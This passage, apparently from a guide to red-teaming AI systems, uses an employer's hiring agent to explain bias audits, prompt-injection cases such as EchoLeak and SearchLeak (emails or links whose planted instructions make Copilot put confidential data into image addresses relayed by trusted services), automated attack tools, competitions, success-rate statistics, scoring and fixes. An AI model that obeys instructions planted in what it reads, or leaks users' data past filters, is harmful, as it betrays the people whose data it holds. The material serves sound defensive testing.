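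Harmful output is harder to judge. In one case Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. The possible harm was to the mental health of a user seeking help, with no attacker involved. Microsoft's team was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests, with scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the harm that each might cause.

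Testers need such guidelines before starting because, after one bad reply, the team may not know how likely it is to recur, why the model produced it or which other prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful. For example, a candidate might respond to a rejection by telling the employer's agent that this was their last hope. Testers should send several versions of that message, and someone from the personnel department should decide in advance what a decent answer would be and when the agent must pass the conversation to a person.

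### Unequal treatment

A hiring system can treat groups unequally because of patterns in the model's training data, because the scoring instructions penalise something more common in one group, or because the software reads some people's documents less accurately. Testers can't detect this from a single résumé, so they need pairs of résumés that differ in only one respect. Researchers have long used this method to study discrimination by human employers.

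The employer could start with 100 realistic résumés for a post it has filled before. Testers copy each résumé and change one signal, such as a name associated with a different ethnic group, a two-year career break or membership of a disabled sports club. If a copy had both a new name and a career break, they couldn't tell which one changed the score. They also use several names for each group, because a name may also suggest an age or social class. Testers score both versions ten times, which gives 2,000 results for each signal, and compare the two averages in each pair.

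The test also needs control pairs, where the two copies differ in a way that should not affect the score, such as having different names from the same group. Suppose the copies with a career break score 3 points lower on average, while the control pairs differ by 0.4 points. If the drop also appears in most of the career-break pairs, the system is responding to the break. If 20 other applicants have scores within that 3-point range, the break could move someone from 25th place to 45th, and a recruiter who opens only the first 30 résumés would never see the application.

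Before the test, the employer has to decide which differences in the results it could defend. A surgeon's recent practice may be relevant to a surgical post, but two years at home with a child probably matter very little for a warehouse job. If managers decide after seeing the results, they will be tempted to justify whatever the system does.

Matched résumés, which differ in only one signal, isolate the system's response to that signal. But real résumés differ in many ways at once, so auditors need selection rates from live use to measure how real groups of applicants fare.

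### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how several weaknesses can combine in a product that companies were already using. The assistant can search an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could have stolen information from those sources by sending the employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the message.

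The email contained instructions that read like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer would then include an image address containing confidential data. The employee's software would automatically try to load the image, and a Microsoft service would pass the request, with the data, to the attacker's server.

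Microsoft had controls against most of this. One filter was meant to detect injected instructions, but the email's wording got past it. Another removed external links from answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but it allowed this request because an approved Microsoft service relayed it. A team that tested each control separately, against the attack it was designed to stop, could have found no weakness in any of them.

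Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and that customers didn't need to do anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak was a working attack on a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

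A similar flaw appeared in Copilot's enterprise search a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that discovered the flaw, describes an attack that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The link carried instructions that Copilot treated as a request from the user. Copilot then searched the user's mail and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard for making such images harmless ran only after Copilot had finished writing, when the browser had already requested the image. The Next Web reports that Microsoft registered the flaw on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. Microsoft has since fixed it.

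EchoLeak is still the better documented case, with a published timeline, an academic analysis and two severity scores, while most of what is known about SearchLeak comes from its finder. In both cases, a trusted Microsoft service fetched an outside address and carried the data out. A team that had turned the last step of EchoLeak into a general test and run it on every service the browser trusted might have caught SearchLeak sooner.

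### Testing by hand and by program

Human testers do best with chains like these. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions, planted instructions that made the system write a script using those functions, and then ran the script to extract private data. The testers wrote every prompt by hand, which was slow, and the work depended on somebody seeing how three modest weaknesses might be combined.

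Programs are better at repeating and varying prompts. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free toolkit with collections of prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt in other forms, automated attack strategies and tools that score the replies. It can send the same prompt many times and use one model to attack another. Garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company Nvidia, sends a model ready-made probes from its library and flags replies that look like failures. A scanner like this is useful for a quick check when the employer's vendor changes the model. PyRIT suits testers who want to build attacks, such as the 1,200 résumé scorings, around their own system.

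Automated attackers are becoming more elaborate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses eight teams of two AI agents to search for an injection that works, and each agent can make up to 20 attempts on the target. The paper measures the share of scenarios in which the target resists every attempt up to a set number. These attackers are a harder test than a fixed list of prompts because they adapt to what they learn.

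A large number of successful attacks may still represent only a few ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks for a small model. PISmith broke into 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke into 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with attacks they had not seen. At worst, the version trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the version trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

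The test had only forty tasks, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition. A tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it, and the checks meant to ensure variety measure only differences in wording, so changing capital letters can satisfy them. If a vendor tells the employer that its product has survived thousands of attacks, the employer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

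### Public competitions

A competition brings in more people, with more varied ways of thinking, than any company employs. In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Participants attacked anonymous agents that had simulated tools and tried to make them break specific rules, such as by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could address an agent directly or plant instructions in the data it read. Automated judges assessed each submission, and experts from the British and American government institutes could settle appeals.

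Every model failed repeatedly, with direct attacks succeeding in 5.7 per cent of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1 per cent. The higher rate for indirect attacks supports the employer's decision to begin with what the system reads. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most agents broke nearly all the rules being tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

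The successor that Dziemian and colleagues describe took place in late 2025, with newer models and only indirect attacks.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Success rates in the later contest ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from 27.1 per cent in the first contest doesn't measure progress, because the organisers of the first divided successes by sessions and those of the second by attempts, the scenarios were different, and most attacks in the second also had to stay concealed. Participants in the second contest could see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers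 usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

Two of the organisers' results matter to anyone who keeps saved attacks. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Saved attacks that came from a weak model may therefore reveal little about a strong one. The organisers also found 19 similar attacks that together worked on nine models. These attacks began with harmless material, such as a job application, before the malicious command.

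Gray Swan has since run the contest repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the largest round so far, which opened in October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. The most successful participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it.

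The employer is unlikely to run its own competition, but it can ask its vendor whether the model was tested in one and how it performed. The results will not cover the employer's résumé reader, scoring instructions or agent permissions.

### Following an agent through a whole task

An agent rarely does harm in one step. To leak an applicant's details, the hiring agent might have to read a hostile email, search the database, open a file and send a message. If it does the first three and fails at the last, a tester who checks only whether the message was sent will record a safe result, even though a small change to the attack might have made the last step succeed.

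*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, August 2026) proposes a way to measure how far an attack on an AI agent gets. For each harmful goal, testers list the tool calls needed to reach it, in order. The agent's progress score is *M*/*K*, where *K* is the number of calls on the list and *M* is the number the agent has completed in order, counting from the first. The agent may take other actions in between. An agent that makes the first three of four calls scores 0.75.

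Their red-teaming method, TrajRed, uses this score to train a model that writes attacks. The model begins with standard templates and produces ten variations for each task. The researchers run every variation on the target agent, compare the scores and train the model to write attacks more like the ones that got further, giving more weight to large differences in score. They tested it in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, using 141 combinations of task and attack that the model had not seen in training.

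TrajRed's attacks succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 34.9 per cent for the best rival automated method and 21.3 per cent for the best fixed template. The rate ranged from 16.9 per cent on office tasks to 77.1 per cent in Slack, a messaging program. A version trained only on final success or failure reached 37.0 per cent, so following the whole sequence added about five percentage points.

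The score can overstate how much an attack achieved, as one of the paper's examples shows. A user asked the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages, while a planted instruction told it to copy the messages from every channel to an outside website. The attack failed but still scored 0.833, because the agent completed five of the six steps on the harmful path. Those five steps were listing the channels and reading them, which the user's request may well have required anyway. Testers should run the same task without the attack and subtract the progress the agent makes on those steps from the score.

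Zhu and Yang also turned the riskiest sequences into a defence called TrajGuard, which checks each proposed action and each piece of incoming text while the agent works. It cut TrajRed's success rate from 41.8 per cent to zero. TrajGuard had learned from TrajRed's attacks, so its equally good result against two other automated methods is more impressive. With TrajGuard, the agent completed 52.7 per cent of its normal tasks, compared with 54.0 per cent without it. A conventional detector cut TrajRed's success rate to 6.4 per cent, but the agent then completed only 27.8 per cent of its normal tasks.

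All the target agents were small open models, and their results suggest that a weak agent can appear secure. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fell for only 0.1 per cent of attacks but completed only 10.2 per cent of its normal tasks. It was probably too limited to carry out the attacker's instructions. A similar limitation may explain why, in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of runs but the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 per cent. If the hiring agent resists every attack but also fails to book half the interviews, the employer has learned little about its security and should repeat the tests once the agent can do its job.

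## Measuring, ranking and fixing what was found

A finding is one weakness shown by a test, written up in enough detail that someone other than the tester can reproduce the failure before repairing the hiring system. The cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe use the parts of Microsoft's threat model as headings. A finding about a language model also needs the settings and the number of attempts, because the same input can produce a different output on the next run.

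| Field | What the employer might record |
|---|---|
| System version | Test copy, with the version numbers of the scoring model and text extractor and the scoring instructions of 3 June |
| Settings | Randomness at the vendor's default, injection filter off |
| Input | The original résumé file with its hidden line, and the job description |
| Output | Score 94, 6th of 300. The clean copy scored 61 and came 188th. |
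| Attempts | 10 runs, 7 successes, all saved |
| Grader | A language model with written instructions. A recruiter confirmed all 7 successes. |
| Impact | A weak applicant takes an interview place, and the agent sends the invitation without approval |
| Owner | The manager of the recruitment systems, who must reply by 19 June |

The version and settings are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 corrects some earlier results from Gray Swan, which tests Anthropic's models. Runs labelled as having the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off had used it, because a default had changed. In one coding test of Fable 5.1, a safety filter redirected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95 per cent of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded on 9.77 per cent of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369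 that Fable 5.1 answered. A record that listed only the product's name would have attributed Opus 4.8's failures to Fable 5.1.

Testers should also save every attempt, including failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that mistakes in a success rate are often impossible to correct later without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments because data from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

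### How often the attack works

One finding proves that an attack can work, but not how often. For that, the employer needs an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the failure. Suppose testers extend their earlier comparison of planted and clean résumés to 1,000 distinct résumés, each containing a planted instruction and scored once. A second language model, used as an automated grader, compares every résumé with the job description and its place in the ranking. It flags 46 as wrongly promoted, a rate of 4.6 per cent.

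The testers have to define "wrongly promoted" before they count. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, might break it for seven and would not for two. A high success rate on those ten prompts is therefore poor evidence of danger. The employer's count would be misleading in the same way if it included a strong applicant who moved from third place to second.

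Another 1,000 résumés would produce a slightly different count. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works well for low rates. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are:

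[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 46 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 6.1 per cent. The simpler textbook formula gives 3.3 to 5.9 per cent, which is close enough here. But when no attack succeeds, the simpler formula puts both ends of the interval at zero, which wrongly implies that the testers have proved the system safe.

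### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The Wilson interval allows for chance in the choice of résumés but not for errors by the grader. Suppose recruiters check a sample by hand and find that the grader catches 90 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. It can be written as:

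corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the employer, that is (0.046 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 4.0 per cent, so roughly 40 of the 1,000 attacks worked. The grader caught 36 of them, missed 4, and flagged another 10 résumés by mistake.

With these error rates, the grader's raw figure is too high when the true rate is below about 9 per cent and too low when it is above that. When the true rate is low, almost every résumé is a failed attack, so even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm produces many false alarms.

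The recruiters' estimates of the grader's errors are also uncertain, and Lee and colleagues' method includes that uncertainty in the interval. If the recruiters had checked 100 successful attacks, some of them from earlier tests, and 300 failed ones, the interval around the corrected rate would run from about 1.8 to 6.0 per cent. With only 100 failed attacks checked, it would run from zero to about 6.5 per cent. When successes are rare, recruiters should therefore spend most of their checking time on failed attacks. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the checks left so much uncertainty that the corrected difference between two test conditions could have been anything from 14.6 percentage points in one direction to 19.7 in the other.

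The sample for these checks should come from the attack test itself, because a grader that does well on ordinary output may do badly on the output of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automated grader had marked as harmful, and people agreed with the grader on only 1,437 of them. Four other graders did little better than chance on average. The sample was probably harder than most, because it included only answers that the first grader had flagged and so left out the many plain refusals that graders easily recognise. Judging whether an answer is harmful is also a vaguer task than judging whether a résumé deserves sixth place. Even so, the employer shouldn't rely on a grader's accuracy figure from somebody else's test.

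Grader errors can also create a false difference between two systems, or between one system before and after a fix. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the grader is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The measured success rate is 60 per cent on the system where the grader mistakes more failed attacks for successes, and 46 per cent on the system where it misses more successes.

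If the employer sets a limit in advance, it can adjust the limit instead of the result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the correction in reverse to the limit. With the employer's grader, a limit of 1 per cent on true successes becomes a limit of about 1.9 per cent on flagged résumés.

### Repeated attempts

An applicant can apply for several posts, or under several names, so a success rate of 4.0 per cent per attempt understates the risk. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Ten attempts at 4.0 per cent give 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34 per cent.

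Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for one way of making a model comply with harmful requests and 31 per cent for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, while the second had one. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The researchers also sent unaltered requests to a model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

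Repeating an attack also increases the chance of a false alarm from the grader. If no attack works but the grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of outputs, 100 attempts will produce at least one false success 63 per cent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. A person should therefore check the flagged output before anyone reports that repeated attempts worked.

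Repeated attempts are not independent when the successes are concentrated in certain résumés. The employer's 4.0 per cent success rate is an average over 1,000 résumés. Every résumé could have a small chance of succeeding, or 40 could always succeed and the other 960 never. In the second case, an applicant gains nothing by sending the same résumé ten times.

Published results show that successful attacks are strongly clustered. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on Claude Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.68 per cent of them succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker should have broken into practically every scenario, but it broke into 27. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of attacks on that model succeeded with one attempt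 and 78.6 per cent within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been very close to 100 per cent.

Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from each one, which raises the chance of success, or if the employer notices the early ones and blocks the rest, which lowers it. The 34 per cent figure illustrates how a low success rate can grow over repeated attempts. To predict what a persistent applicant could achieve, testers would have to send related attempts in sequence and count how many sequences succeed.

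### Deciding what to fix first

The employer can rank its findings by severity, exposure and reversibility. Severity is how much harm one failure does. Exposure is how many people could cause or suffer the failure and how often it happens, which includes the attack success rate. Reversibility depends on whether the employer would notice the failure in time and could undo the harm.

| Order | Finding | Severity | Exposure | Reversibility |
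|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent shows recruiters details of applicants for other posts | High, since it could reveal thousands of people's data | Few recruiters, but one request is enough | None once somebody has copied the data |
| 2 | Text extraction garbles some résumés | High for an applicant who loses the chance of a job | About 240 applicants a year, with no attacker | Good until someone else has the job |
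| 3 | Hidden text raises a weak résumé | Moderate, usually one interview place | Any applicant, with about 4 per cent of attempts succeeding | Good until the interviews |
| 4 | The agent's emails name the wrong meeting room | Low | Most candidates | Easy to correct with a second email |

The rarest failure ranks first here and the most frequent ranks last. Multiplying the three columns into a single score could easily reverse that order, so the employer should show the separate judgements beside any total.

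Security teams usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and produced EchoLeak's two different scores. It rates the effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. That suits an outdated program in the employer's résumé reader, where the same malicious file does the same damage every time. CVSS suits the other findings less well because it has no obvious place for an unfair rejection, or for an attack that works in 4 per cent of attempts. *CORTEX* (2025) similarly criticises CVSS for lacking adjustments for AI and fitting changing or unpredictable behaviour poorly.

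These gaps can produce low scores for serious problems. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Skills that exposed data averaged 1.84 on CVSS and those with supply-chain flaws averaged 2.30, yet a language model reviewing the same skills classed both groups as suspicious. The paper attributes the danger to instructions the agent follows later and components it fetches while running, which a fixed score does not capture. The language model may have overestimated the danger, but the explanation fits the hiring agent, whose behaviour depends on what candidates write to it.

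Changing the scoring scheme can change the ranking. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with CVSS and with OWASP's risk-rating method. Six were critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. One reason may be that OWASP's method includes the attacker's motive, while CVSS includes whether a user must act for the attack to work.

AIVSS, a newer scheme, adds a score for agent features that amplify harm, such as the ability to change its own instructions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applied it to a protocol for payments by agents. The calculation averages the CVSS and agent scores, then adjusts for how mature the threat is and what defences exist. Because of the averaging, adding the agent score can make a flaw look less serious. In one of the paper's calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 became an AIVSS score of 6.3.

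Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale was not designed for hiring, but the employer can borrow the rule about raising levels. The employer should also date every rating, because the harm from the same behaviour can change.

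### Choosing a fix

Zhu and Yang sort defences against planted instructions by where they act. Some inspect incoming content, some mark it off in the prompt, some train the model to resist planted instructions, and some check each action before the agent takes it. A deployer can also remove a permission or a whole feature.

Removing a permission gives the most certain result. If the hiring agent can open only applications that the recruiter using it can open, no prompt can make it reveal the others. Recruiters would lose a convenience, and some may ask for the access back. Removing the permission would fix the first finding in the employer's ranking but not the problem of hidden text, because the scoring model has to read résumés to score them.

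To guard against hidden text, the employer can separate untrusted text from instructions. The extraction software can drop any words that a person looking at the page would not see, which stops white letters on a white background but not a visible sentence in tiny print. The prompt can also place the remaining text between markers that label it as an applicant's material, though this depends on the model not following the marked text as instructions.

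A filter that looks for planted instructions helps, but a persistent attacker may still get through. Anthropic tested such a filter in the same 40 coding scenarios against a stronger automated attacker, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The filter cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent of attempts. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

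An approval step limits the damage when other defences fail. If a recruiter must approve every invitation, a manipulated score no longer leads directly to an interview. If the agent sends 1,200 invitations a year and each check takes two minutes, the checks take 40 hours a year. The step works only if the recruiter reads the résumé during each check, and it does not help qualified applicants who were ranked too low for the recruiter to see.

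A program can also check a model's actions. With both a filter and such a check in place, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios, while 2.64 per cent of attempts succeeded without them. The attacks had been written against an older model, so a new attack aimed at those defences might do better.

Retraining can make a model more resistant everywhere it is used, but usually only the vendor can do it, and nobody can promise that it will stop every attack. The Decoder contrasts OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved with the low success rates against Opus 5. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. By September, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios, Anthropic was reporting 4.8 per cent for Opus 5. Some requests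 in the newer test also went to a fallback model, so the two Opus 5 figures are not strictly comparable. Both show that some attacks still succeed, so the employer should retest after moving to a better model rather than assume the problem is fixed.

Withdrawing a feature is the right choice when the harm is serious and nothing else works well enough. The employer could switch off the ranking and keep the agent for booking interviews, but it would then need another way to handle 300 applications for one post. Having recruiters read only the first 30 to arrive would also be flawed, because the order of arrival is an arbitrary basis for choosing candidates.

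Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one weakness may need several fixes. To deal with hidden text, for example, the employer could strip invisible words, require approval for invitations and ask the vendor to improve the model.

### Retesting and closing the finding

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance unless the organisation tracks its findings, ranks them, acts on them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. They do not expect a company to fix everything, and a named person can accept the risk that remains. The employer should give each finding one owner with a deadline and the authority to change the system, and keep the finding open until someone other than the person who fixed it has retested it.

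The employer's testers should retest with new variants of the attack, because a fix may block only the wording they used before. They should try different phrases, languages and hiding places, such as tiny print or the file's title. In Anthropic's coding tests, switching to the stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3 to over 90 per cent.

Suppose they send 1,000 new résumés and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of no successes would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. The employer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A quick way to estimate this upper limit after *n* trials without a success is 3/*n*. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, ten independent attempts would have about a 3 per cent chance of at least one success.

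The 3/*n* rule covers only attacks like those in the test. A thousand copies of one planted sentence might all fail for the same reason and reveal little about a different sentence. The rule also works only if the grader misses no successes. If the employer's grader still catches only 90 per cent, the limit rises to about 0.33 per cent. Because the grader also wrongly flags 1 per cent of résumés, it will probably flag about ten even if every attack failed. A recruiter can clear those ten by reading them, but nobody will look at a success that the grader missed.

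A partial improvement is harder to establish. If the number of flagged résumés falls from 46 to 31 in a second set of 1,000, the fix appears to have removed about a third of the problem. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 0.2 percentage points to a fall of about 3.2, so chance alone could explain the difference. Testing the same résumés before and after the fix usually gives a more precise comparison, but testers still need new résumés to see whether the fix works more widely.

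Testers also have to check that the system still does its normal work. A program that deletes white text could delete an honest applicant's name and job title if they appear in white letters on a dark blue banner. The retest should include ordinary résumés in many layouts and compare their scores before and after the fix.

The original attack and the best new variants then become regression tests, saved cases that staff rerun after every change to check that an old fault has not returned. Ordinary software usually needs only one run of each test. But if an attack on a language model works 30 per cent of the time, a single run has a 70 per cent chance of missing the fault. Ten independent runs reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. Staff should therefore record with each saved case how many runs it needs and how many successful attacks mean the model has failed the test.

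If the weakness lies in the vendor's model or software, the employer should report it to the vendor privately, include the finding and the invented résumés, and ask for a date by which the vendor will reply. Some vendors have a formal route for such reports. Anthropic, for example, accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Publishing the attack before a fix exists would put other customers at risk. Aim Labs and Microsoft published details of EchoLeak only after the repair. In the meantime, the employer should restrict the affected feature to protect its own applicants.

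The employer should also tell the recruiters who use the system which scores are unreliable and what to do instead of relying on them. If a search of past applications shows that garbled text kept someone from getting a fair reading, and the post is still open, the employer should tell that applicant and have a recruiter read the original résumé.

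## Judging how much a red-team exercise shows

Board members, customers and regulators rarely see the test files, logs and retests behind a red-team exercise. They have to decide how far to rely on a report, which is often short. Weeks of careful work and an afternoon with a list of stock prompts can produce reports that look the same.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that AI red teaming could come close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. They reviewed 104 research papers, public comments sent to NIST, and six publicly described exercises. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a mixture of models at DEF CON.

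The exercises varied widely in scope and length. Some teams looked for one kind of danger, such as risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Two companies mentioned six or seven months of testing before release, whereas paid members of the public and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. People with so little time tended to return to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so perhaps nobody tried the harder ones.

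Readers also lacked much of the information they needed to judge the work. Only three of the six exercises came with examples of harmful output, and only one came with its full set of 38,961 attacks. None came with a complete account of its cost. Every exercise exposed problems, but none led a company to withhold a model. Descriptions of the fixes were often too vague for an outsider to check.

Feffer and colleagues' charge of theatre applies to treating red teaming as the answer to every risk, not to red teaming itself. They also noted that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Because they relied on public accounts, some of the missing details may exist in internal reports. Releasing a model isn't proof of theatre either, since the company may have fixed the worst problems first, but an outsider couldn't tell whether it had.

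### What has changed since 2024

Guidance has improved more than disclosure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* now promotes repeatable, traceable tests with standard records that auditors and regulators can use, although the companion specification on red teaming is unfinished. A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, requires security testing before a system's release and calls for operators to test it again before deploying it. The standard also encourages the use of independent testers, according to *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* by HackerOne, which sells such testing. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* aims to help buyers distinguish serious testing from superficial collections of jailbreaks.

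Companies still publish little about their own tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found no results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Agents for business use had the largest gaps, with 66 per cent of the safety information missing, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants. The companies may have run tests they didn't publish, and a paying customer can ask to see the results in confidence.

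Customers may learn little from a mention of testing alone. According to the index, HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, names a firm that penetration-tested its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues could find neither the method nor the results. Breeze also selects its underlying model automatically. Customers relying on public information therefore know that a test took place, but not what the testers tried or whether they tested the model now in use.

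Sinha and colleagues say that conventional security testers have a strong culture of reporting flaws to the people affected, while AI red teams often have no explicit arrangement for holding themselves or their hosts to account. They recommend that testers accept a duty to disclose what they find and that hosts accept a duty to receive it.

### Pressure on the testers

Testers with good methods can still produce a weak report if their employer doesn't want bad news. *Organization Matters* describes how this happens, based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They included university researchers, people on government projects, and staff of technology companies and outside testing firms. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

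Timing caused much of the conflict. Eleven interviewees said testing began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One tester's team got into the back end of a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. The defending engineers, known as the blue team, could not repair the flaw, and managers ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. Another recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders win. The researchers call this organisational resistance.

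A less obvious problem was familiarity, which they call organisational inertia. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws where those colleagues expect them. One manager told testers to avoid attacks already documented online because the engineers would have fixed them, an assumption that a regression test should check.

The third obstacle, "organizational mediocracy", is doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One outside expert tested a government chatbot against an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". A red-team report from such a company can be accurate but cover only the harms on an official list.

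The researchers recommend starting red teaming early in development, when changes are easier to make, and continuing it throughout. They want testers to study real users, both vulnerable people and those who would misuse the system. They also call for support from senior managers and for outsiders who are freer to speak. Testers also need standing within the company. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and elsewhere the red team consisted of four part-time interns.

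Accounts from seventeen people, found through social networks and personal introductions, can't establish how common these pressures are in China or anywhere else. The accounts do show how a company can weaken a test without falsifying any results. A finished report is unlikely to mention a manager's hint, so its reader should ask who had the power to stop the exercise and whether anyone used it.

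### Testing the model or the whole system

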